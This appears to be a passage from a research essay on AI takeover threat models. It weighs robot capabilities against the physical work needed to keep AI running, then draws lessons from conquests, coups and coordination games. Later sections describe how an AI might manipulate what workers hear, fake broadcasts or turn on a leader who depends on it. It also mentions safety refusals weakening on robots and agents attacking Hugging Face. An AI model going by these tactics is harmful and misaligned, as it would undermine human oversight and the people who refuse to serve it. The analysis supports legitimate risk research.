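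Binder's case also depends on robots being cheap to keep running. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Lee worries about robots that break down after a week. This robot does $5,040 worth of work in a week, so if it needed a $3,000 repair every week, it would take nearly 15 weeks to pay for itself. If each repair cost more than $5,040, it would never pay for itself.

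Testing may be slow as well. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan argues that systems have to fail in real conditions to learn from those failures, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. That is a serious objection to tenfold growth within a few years, and a stronger one to the fastest forecasts. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers the case for output doubling every week, which would mean thousandfold growth in ten weeks. Binder's figures do not support that rate, because they are calculated for factories that keep using the methods of 2017.

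Some tasks may be impossible to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone else could move to the remaining jobs. This answers the objection about growth well, but the people doing that one task could still stop the other 19. An economy could therefore grow enormously without AI becoming self-sufficient. Cotra worries that the number of essential people might fall to thousands or hundreds. An AI would then need only a few helpers, whether willing or frightened.

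One reader of Understanding AI suggested banning robots that can do the physical jobs only people can do now, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Binder thinks the ban would fail because production would move to whichever country allowed it, and that country would soon be much richer. His argument is strong against a general ban on robots but weaker against a rule for a single essential step, such as making the most advanced chips, which for now depends heavily on the Taiwanese company TSMC. If governments required people to stay in charge of that step, AI could still grow rich and influential, but it could not replace its own hardware without people.

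## What AI can do in physical work

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether software or hardware limits robots more. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence, because developers have begun to connect the general-purpose models behind software agents to robots.

### How robot foundation models work

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that can direct a robot through many tasks. The best-known kind takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements, so researchers call it a vision-language-action model. Developers usually start with a model already trained to connect images with text. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, which pair the camera images from each moment with the motor movements that followed.

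A model large enough to interpret a kitchen scene is too slow to keep a robot upright, so companies often stack several models. In Figure's *Helix*, a system for humanoid robots, a slow model interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one turns the result into movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that adds a balance controller, trained entirely in simulation, beneath these two models. The fast model now receives images from cameras in the head and palms, fingertip touch readings, and the position of the robot's body. It controls every joint, including those in the fingers.

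*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Lan, Li et al., 2026) describes a newer approach in which a general model such as GPT-6 Astra makes the decisions without special training for the task. If someone asks for the red cup, the model finds it in the camera image, calls a separate grasping program, and checks a new image to see whether the gripper is holding the cup. If the cup is still on the shelf, the model can look from another side and try a different grasp.

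### Why software agents improve faster

Lan and colleagues attribute much of the progress of software agents to four conditions that physical work largely lacks.

| Condition | Software | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Agents read files and write commands as text | Cameras can't see weight, friction or hidden objects, and a command may not have its intended effect |
| Checkable results | Tests run quickly and give the same answer each time | Somebody has to look, and AI judges tend to report success when the picture is unclear |
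| Plentiful data | Decades of public code | Robots produce data only as fast as they move |
| Cheap practice | Thousands of copies can run at once and restart | Simulators handle cloth, liquids and contact poorly, and someone often has to reset a real scene |

Using a computer through its screen mainly weakens the first condition, while physical work weakens all four. The explanation is plausible, but a missing condition may leave AI behind in a domain without slowing its rate of improvement there. In METR's study, AI was well behind in computer use compared with software but improved about as fast. It improved much more slowly in self-driving, the only physical domain in the study.

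Data for training robots is very scarce. DROID, a well-known collection of robot recordings, contains about 350 hours, which 50 people took 12 months to gather. By comparison, OpenAI trained Codex, an early coding model, on code from 54 million public repositories. Companies are trying to fill the gap with video of people doing chores. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to build a large training set. But video only shows how a hand moves, not how hard it presses.

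More training data helps a robot most when it works somewhere it didn't train. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls doing even a simple task in a new setting the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. In *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), Sunday, a company developing a home robot called Memo, reports that a model without broad pretraining folded laundry successfully 96% of the time in conditions it had trained on, but only 14% of the time in new ones. Success in new conditions rose to 90% with an eighth of the company's pretraining data, and to 100% with all of it. Each figure comes from 50 attempts. If other tasks respond the same way, companies could fairly quickly end the shortage of data for any chore they are willing to pay people to record.

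### Errors, delays and wear

A robot can't undo dropping a glass the way a coding agent can restore an earlier version of a program it broke. Mistakes are therefore more serious for robots, both in use and in training. Even stopping a robot to prevent a mistake creates a lot of work if someone then has to reset the scene. In one analysis that Lan and colleagues cite, a monitor that stopped robots before they failed was worth having only if its false alarm rate was below a threshold of 2% to 3.3%.

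Physical work also continues while a model thinks. The age of the information behind a movement is

Δt = t(effect) − t(capture)

where t(capture) is when the camera took the picture and t(effect) is when the resulting movement takes effect. Astra took 18.56 seconds per decision in one test where it controlled a robot directly. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover 26 metres in that time. In another test, Astra needed 250 decisions, averaging almost 40 seconds each, to produce a 30-second walk. That is about two and three-quarter hours of computation, and the walk was possible only because the simulator paused during each decision.

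Tests that pause while a model thinks can therefore make AI look much safer than it is. In a simulation of city navigation, eight models safely completed 19.8% of the hardest routes with pauses, but 0.7% without them. They reached their destinations about as often in both cases, but had 12 times as many collisions without pauses. Faster models would reduce this problem, and a robot can leave quick reactions to its lower layers, as Helix does.

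Robots also change with use as motors heat up, battery voltage drops and cameras shift. When researchers varied only such details of hardware and setup in a simulation, the success rate of eight robot models fell from 93.2% to 50.9% at the most severe setting. That result supports Lee's emphasis on hardware, although better software might compensate.

### Trials in unfamiliar homes and workplaces

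Robot companies publish many videos of impressive work but fewer counts of how often their robots fail. The table separates the demonstrations from the counts. All the results come from the companies themselves, and Lan and colleagues are the source for those from Figure and Dyna Robotics.

| System | Work | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ACT-2 | Folding laundry in unseen homes | 99.1% of 785 attempts | Measured trial |
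| Dyna-2 | Work at customer sites absent from its data | Met customers' criteria 87% of the time | Measured trial |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | Whole tasks in 30 unseen homes | 56% | Measured trial |
| Figure's Helix 02 | Unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes | Completed | Demonstration |
| Dyna-2.1 | An hour of work in a laundry room | Completed | Demonstration |
| Sunday's ACT-1 | Clearing tables and loading dishwashers in rented homes | No success rate | Demonstration |

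Sunday fixed its grading rules in advance, and two people checked each attempt. The robot could start from crumpled piles and baskets on the floor. But the trial excluded socks, bras and underwear, and it covered only one chore. Sunday has shown the same model vacuuming, tidying toys and making coffee without measuring how reliably it does these tasks.

A 99.1% success rate still leaves work for people. If failures are independent, the robot has a 76% chance of folding a basket of 30 garments without a failure. The basket would take about 70 minutes at the robot's average speed. A failed fold does almost no harm, so this rate may be good enough for laundry, but it would be far too low for work near high-voltage cables.

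Sunday's earlier demonstration in rented homes and Figure's dishwasher film show that robots can do these longer jobs at least once. Figure's 56% success rate is a better guide to how robots perform when nobody selects the best take, because the company counted any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure. Some products rely on people for chores the robot can't yet do alone. 1X, for example, sells its home humanoid, NEO, with remote supervision by an expert.

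### General models at the controls

Astra succeeded at 22.48% of tasks by sending movements directly to the robot on RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark on which Claude Fable 5.2 reportedly beat most specialised systems. A model from the previous generation managed 0.88% with the same controls, and none of the 40 public systems trained specially for robots did better than Astra. This is evidence for Cotra's view that general progress in AI would help robots a great deal, and that skill at physical tasks can rise along with skill at software.

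The size of the gain is uncertain. Astra had a written recipe for each task and the specialised systems did not, and its reported scores on RoboDojo range from 22% to 85% depending on the tools and rules. One team estimated that the benchmark allows 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion per task, but the computation took 55 minutes on average. Even the best models do badly on broader tests. Astra completed 19% of the tasks in RobotWorld, including none of the 11 walking tasks. In a test with a simulated humanoid, the best model found its target in 65% of attempts but finished the task in only 17%, mostly because it lost track of its own body.

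Tests on real robots are rarer. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot and asked them to deliver butter. The Andon Labs researchers chose a robot with no arms so that the test would measure planning and judgment rather than dexterity. The models could drive, turn, take photographs, read a map and send messages. They attempted five parts of the job and then the whole delivery, five times each. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the building drove the same robot through a web page.

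| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient takes the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 40%, compared with 95% for people. A single run changes a model's score on a task by 20 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but the gap between models and people is too large to be luck. A version of Gemini that Google trained specially for reasoning about robots scored 27%, so that training didn't obviously help.

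The models did worst on tasks that involved people. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove off six seconds later. Luna and Mona, the AI managers of a shop and a café, made similar mistakes about what people would do, even without a robot to control. Misjudging people may hold AI back in both physical and office work. However, these models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how Astra or Fable 5.2 would do.

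Sharrock and colleagues also found that physical weaknesses could undermine a model's attempts to act safely. One model drove towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and fell down them. Safety training may also carry over poorly to robots. Lan and colleagues describe a later experiment in which six leading models refused 72% of the requests in a safety test when given them as text, but only 18% when controlling a real robot.

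### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether Claude could help beginners use a robot dog. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, were split at random into two teams and tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long as the other team and was the only one to make substantial progress towards autonomous fetching. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

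Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming tasks ten months later with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, approved commands and told the model when to move on. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

| Who did the work | Time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
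| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The model wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude had, and much of it worked the first time. It still couldn't fetch the ball. It could get the dog behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but not with enough control to bring it all the way back.

Claude's large improvements were mostly on software tasks, such as reading a camera feed and recognising a ball. Bringing back the ball requires watching where it rolls after each push and correcting the next one, which people learned to do with a hand controller after some practice. The result fits the breadth argument, because Claude improved hugely at one skill but couldn't finish the job without another. But models may soon gain the missing skill. The human teams also failed to program the robot to fetch the ball, but a researcher with more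 robotics experience succeeded, and Ilie and colleagues think current models very likely could too, given more time and better tools.

Anthropic had made no special effort to improve Claude at robotics between the two experiments. That is a reason for anyone tracking risk to test physical skills even in models that companies build for office work.

### Robots in factories and warehouses

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in operation worldwide in 2025, up 9% in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, but the total grew by about 400,000, so roughly 200,000 older robots must have left service. China has about 2 million industrial robots, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

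Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, and Amazon reports operating more than a million robots in its warehouses. Robot counts are a poor measure of AI's physical competence, because most industrial robots repeat motions that engineers programmed for one product in one place, and a new product or layout means more engineering. Amazon's picking robot, which has a sense of touch, still needs people to take over items it can't handle.

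Humanoid robots are doing some paid work. Lan and colleagues report that Agility's Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 containers for the logistics company GXO, and that Figure's robots worked ten-hour shifts at a BMW plant, where they helped produce more than 30,000 cars. The companies haven't said how often people intervened. A ten-hour shift of short, identical movements is not a ten-hour task in METR's sense, because the robot can start each movement afresh.

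### Automated laboratories

Laboratories have kept machines running for longer. A mobile robot chemist carried out 688 experiments over eight days, and the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days. Other scientists later disputed whether the A-Lab's products were new and whether its software had identified them correctly. If the software misinterprets results, an automated laboratory can run for weeks without producing any knowledge.

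Automated laboratories could shorten one of the delays that limit AI research systems by letting an AI run experiments without waiting for people. For now, these laboratories work only with materials and procedures their designers prepared. Coscientist, an agent built on a language model, has planned and carried out chemistry experiments, but that is far from running a laboratory where equipment breaks and supplies arrive late.

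### Data centres, power plants and chip factories

An AI that wanted to survive without people would need machines to run the places that supply its electricity and chips. In all three kinds of facility below, software already handles much of the routine operation, and people do most of the repairs.

| Facility | What machines do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Share out computing work, avoid failed servers, control cooling, switch to backup power | Replace parts, repair cables and cooling equipment, install servers, bring fuel for generators |
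| Power plant | Adjust output, monitor equipment, shut it down when readings become dangerous | Overhaul turbines, fix leaks, deal with unusual faults |
| Chip factory | Carry wafers between machines, process them, schedule the work | Maintain and recalibrate machines, trace the causes of defects, install new equipment |

Robots are beginning to help with inspection, which lies between the two columns. Boston Dynamics' customers have more than 1,500 of its four-legged Spot robots, and Google's models can read gauges for the robots. In a demonstration, Google's Gemini 4 Argon built a simulation of a task, practised in it, and then controlled a real Spot. A robot like this could find a leaking valve, but a person would still have to replace the valve.

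Repairs lack all four conditions that help software agents. Each fault is a little different, few recordings exist of people fixing it, a repair can look finished when it isn't, and robots can't practise on a working turbine. Data centres are probably the easiest of the three to automate, because each contains thousands of similar servers that its owner can design for robots to handle. Chip factories are probably the hardest, if Lee is right about how much unwritten knowledge their workers have.

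Reliability would determine how many people such places still needed. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 servers and 5% of them need a repair each year. A robot that succeeded 56% of the time, as Figure's did in homes, would leave 2,200 repairs a year for people. One that succeeded 99.1% of the time, as Sunday's did with laundry, would leave 45, which one technician could do if the failed attempts had damaged nothing else. Companies have not yet shown that robots can do this kind of work at either success rate. Lan and colleagues know of no robot that has held a continuing job in an unstructured setting, rather than just completing single tasks, without people intervening to fix problems.

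## What seizures of power by small groups show

When a small group takes over a country, most people carry on working, and a technician who kept repairing servers for an AI would be doing the same. Past conquests and coups offer some evidence on how few people can take control, which skills they need, and whether the leaders must have all those skills themselves.

### Three conquests

In 2020 Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described three small European expeditions that defeated much larger powers. He concluded that an AI might take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances even if its technology, strategy and diplomacy were only somewhat better than its opponents'.

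In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. In the capital, Tenochtitlan, he took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The capital then rebelled and drove him out with heavy losses. By the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so about 1% of his army was Spanish.

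Cortés was a persuasive negotiator, but he couldn't speak to anyone in Mexico without help. At first he needed two interpreters. Jerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard, translated between Spanish and Maya, and Malintzin, an enslaved woman, translated between Maya and the Aztecs' language, Nahuatl.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. He promised to come in peace, ambushed the emperor at their meeting, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. He then allied with some Inca generals and ruled through puppet emperors. One of these emperors, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital. Pizarro was a soldier who couldn't read. His partner Diego de Almagro gathered men and supplies, and another partner, the priest Hernando de Luque, raised money.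 His interpreters were young Andean men the Spaniards had taken on an earlier voyage.

Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Portuguese ships and armour were better, but not dramatically so. He also exploited local conflicts. At Goa, for example, a privateer named Timoji urged him to attack and supplied men. Afonso captured Goa and Malacca, but he failed to take Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515, so Kokotajlo is too generous in writing that he had completed his plan by 1513.

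Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. His "non-expert guess" is that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before. Spain had conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for decades. On this account, much of the leaders' skill came from other people's experience.

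### Petrograd in 1917

The Bolsheviks, a revolutionary socialist party, took Petrograd, the Russian capital, in about two days. Their leader, Vladimir Lenin, was a writer and party organiser with no military experience, and he had spent most of the previous months in hiding. Leon Trotsky chaired the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies. Its Military Revolutionary Committee sent representatives to the regiments stationed in the city, most of which accepted them or stayed out of the fighting. Armed factory workers, soldiers and sailors then occupied the bridges, railway stations, telephone exchange and State Bank. Trotsky later estimated that no more than 30,000 people took part, in a city of about two million.

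On the morning of 25 October, by the calendar Russia then used, the committee announced that the government had fallen. Most of the ministers were still in the Winter Palace, and the Bolsheviks didn't arrest them until that night.

The Bolsheviks needed other skills to keep power. Civil servants went on strike, and the State Bank's staff refused for weeks to release money, until the Bolsheviks took some by force. Few party members could command an army, so the Red Army used nearly 50,000 former imperial officers in the civil war that followed. It assigned political commissars to watch them and threatened to punish the families of those who deserted. The party therefore relied on people who often opposed it for military skill, and it needed a large organisation to control them.

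### How often coups succeed

Famous victories are a biased sample. Coups allow a fairer count, because researchers have also recorded the failures.

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. They count it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They checked 14 earlier datasets against news archives and left out rumours, popular uprisings, foreign invasions and leaders who seized extra power for themselves. This left 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 33% in Europe, which had only 12 attempts, to 56% in Asia. An updated version of the data in *Coups and regimes* has 491 attempts and almost the same success rate.

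An even chance is surprisingly good, but plotters choose when to act, and many give up before doing anything that counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate dataset covering 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. Including undiscovered plots would lower it further.

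Powell and Thyne's definition also requires the plotters to already hold positions inside the state, so their figures are a poor guide to the chances of an escaped AI on rented servers. An AI that an army used to plan its operations would be a closer match, though still not a very close one. Under the seven-day rule, a group that loses power after eight days counts as a success, even though it did not take lasting control.

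### Coups as games of expectations

Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016), a revised edition of a 1968 handbook, explains step by step how to overthrow a government. According to the definition quoted in *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999), plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to remove the government's control of the rest. This works because officials and soldiers usually obey orders from the right office. The plotters must act in many places at once, before their opponents can respond, so they need many trained people and normally recruit them from the armed forces.

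Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, says that Luttwak treats a coup as a battle that the more competent side tends to win, while others treat it as a kind of election in which each side seeks support for its cause. The political scientist Naunihal Singh rejects both views. His *Seizing power* draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, partly to protect their soldiers.

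Singh therefore calls coups coordination games. In such a game, according to his definition in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". A simple version shows how this can override an officer's own preferences. Suppose that ending up on the winning side is worth S more to an officer than ending up on the losing side, and that staying loyal is worth an extra d to him whoever wins. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, he does better by joining it when

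p > 1/2 + d/(2S)

Suppose an officer dislikes a coup, but being on the winning side matters five times as much to him as that dislike. He joins once he thinks the coup's chance of success is above 60%. If enough officers reason this way, a false report that the coup has already succeeded can make it succeed.

This also explains how a minority can win. In Filan's *46* (2025), a podcast interview, Tom Davidson describes plotters who control a tenth of the army, seize important buildings and frighten commanders into silence. The other soldiers may prefer the old government, but they can't safely find out how many of their colleagues agree. Some plotters call a meeting of senior officers and announce that everyone present supports the coup. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support it.

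Singh found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers. Generals can use their contacts and authority to control what other officers hear, and people more readily believe that a general has the army's support.

### Turkey in 2016

The plotters of the July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey had plenty of force but couldn't convince others that they would win. They had tanks and aircraft and took over the state broadcaster, but they used a newsreader to deliver an anonymous statement. Singh told Gladstone, in *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, that this lacked credibility. A general who shows his face takes a serious personal risk, so viewers assume he expects to win.

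The plotters also failed to kill or capture President Erdoğan, who addressed the country by phone on CNN Türk, which they had not yet shut down. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup. The plotters' aircraft attacked targets in Ankara, but Singh considers violence a sign of weakness in a coup, because plotters seldom need it when everyone expects them to win.

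Controlling several channels would not have silenced the president in a country where so many people had phones. Orbach therefore thinks Singh's emphasis on seizing the main broadcaster is dated, and that plotters now have to compete with their opponents' messages instead of blocking them.

### Whether looking inevitable is enough

A weaker side can defeat a much stronger one by making its own success look inevitable. The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup had more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, who spread claims that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. According to Orbach, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off their attack on the parliament. In Singh's view, Spain's king stopped a coup in 1981 with a single broadcast.

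Other cases suggest limits. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites Ghana in 1967, where plotters gained control of outgoing messages but loyal mid-level officers arrested them anyway. Orbach adds two cases that predate Singh's data. In Germany in 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to crush it. Loyalty was so strong in both countries that d in the formula was probably very large. If d is at least as large as S, an officer stays loyal even when he is certain the coup will succeed.

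Looking certain to win also depends on things that skill with words can't supply, such as official authority. Yeltsin was Russia's elected president, and Spain's king wore his uniform and medals on television. An AI could fake such a broadcast, but the real president or king might then appear and deny it, as Erdoğan did when rumours spread that he was fleeing the country.

The effect may not last, either. Cortés ruled through a captive emperor for months, then had to fight his way out of the city. In Berlin in March 1920, soldiers installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor and the elected government fled. Workers began a general strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. So shaping expectations may be the main reason a coup succeeds in its first hours, when its leaders already have rank and troops, but it is not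 enough to keep them in control.

Berlin in 1920 is also the most encouraging of these cases for people who might one day have to refuse to work for an AI. Refusing is a coordination game too, and the German workers had trade unions and political parties that told them others were stopping work. An AI that controlled what workers heard about one another could make each of them think that no one else was refusing.

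### Where the skills came from

| Group | What the leaders brought | What they got from others |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés | Negotiation, command, a willingness to take extreme risks | Translation, local knowledge, most of the fighting |
| Pizarro | Command, experience of earlier expeditions | Money, supplies, translation, an existing system of government |
| Afonso | Naval warfare, a long-term plan | Local knowledge, extra troops, reinforcements from Portugal |
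| Bolsheviks | Propaganda, political organisation | Armed workers and sailors, a mostly passive garrison, later trained officers |
| Turkish plotters | Tanks, aircraft, military training | Too little support from the rest of the army |

Some of the leaders were generalists and others were specialists. Cortés had worked as a notary and colonial official before he commanded an expedition, so he resembles the founders in Lazear's model, who need some skill at everything. Pizarro and Lenin were narrower and relied on partners. In every successful group, the leaders and the people they recruited had a wide range of skills between them, so the cases support the view that taking control requires breadth, but not that one person or one AI system has to supply it.

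The leaders did share one ability, judging what other people would do. Cortés and Pizarro knew which promises they could break and which outrages their hosts would tolerate. Some writers consider this kind of strategic skill more important than the number of domains an AI has mastered. AI still seems weak at it. The AI managers of the shop and the café misjudged staff and customers, who were much easier to predict than a rival emperor.

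The groups also took over organisations that already existed. Pizarro could use the captive Inca emperor because millions of people obeyed the emperor. The Spaniards did much worse where there was no such ruler to capture. The Mapuche in southern Chile, who had no central government, kept their independence for centuries. Small groups may therefore find a highly centralised society easier to seize. If hospitals, banks and armies all came to depend on a few AI systems, whoever controlled those systems could give orders to everyone else, much as Pizarro could through the emperor.

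### Disease, allies and famous successes

The historian Matthew Restall argues that disease, divisions among the local peoples and steel weapons explain the Spanish conquests better than the genius of a few men. The conquerors' reputation for genius comes partly from the surviving accounts. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that the Spaniards' letters and memoirs presented their conquests as a just war, and the writers also had good reason to exaggerate their own roles.

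Disease mattered, especially in Peru, where an epidemic struck before Pizarro arrived. But smallpox reached central Mexico only in 1520, after Cortés had captured the emperor, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's victories at all. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reports that reading more history didn't change his overall view. He is probably right that disease doesn't make the cases irrelevant, though an AI might have to wait for a comparable disaster.

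The objection about allies is stronger. The people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's main allies, had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and saw themselves as recruiting the Spaniards. If they did most of the fighting, the conquest is poor evidence that 500 men can defeat an empire, but it is still good evidence that a small group can end up in charge of a war that other people are fighting for their own reasons. Spain later broke its treaties with its local allies and took control of the whole region.

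Kokotajlo responds to the charge that he picked famous successes by noting that all three expeditions came from one small region within a few decades. He says that the conquistadors had few failures to weigh against these successes, but some were terrible. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico eight years later. The three cases show that such conquests are possible, but they are weak evidence of how often attempts succeed.

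AI systems also differ from human conspirators in ways that work for and against them. Copies of one model might not have to worry about informers, one of the main dangers of plotting. But they would also tend to make the same mistakes, as when hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about a check that wasn't running. Human recruits might also be more reluctant to follow an AI than a general or a foreign captain. They might overcome that reluctance if they hated their rulers enough, much as the Tlaxcalans joined forces with strangers they had just been fighting.

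### If AI replaced the recruits

Needing recruits limits what leaders can do. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that eventually returned power to civilians because it couldn't run the country without the many people who were dissatisfied with it. Elected leaders who try to remove the checks on their power are similarly limited because they need officials and soldiers, many of whom have scruples or want a respectable justification.

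In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how AI could remove this limit. A head of state could replace reluctant officials with AI systems that follow orders, and eventually soldiers with robots. Davidson told Filan that not all of these systems would need to be loyal to the plotters. It could be enough if 10% were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing during a crisis.

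A leader who replaces generals, engineers and tax collectors with AI still needs the same breadth of competence, but the AI has to supply it, including for the physical jobs. Current systems could replace propagandists and some analysts much more easily than soldiers or repair crews. So for now a leader could use AI to get by with fewer people, but would still need many of them.

A human-led coup could also make it easier for AI to seize power. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, the leader would have to trust the AI systems that carried out the coup, and would have few people left to keep them under control. The systems could then turn on the leader, much as the Spaniards turned on the Tlaxcalans after the Aztecs were beaten.
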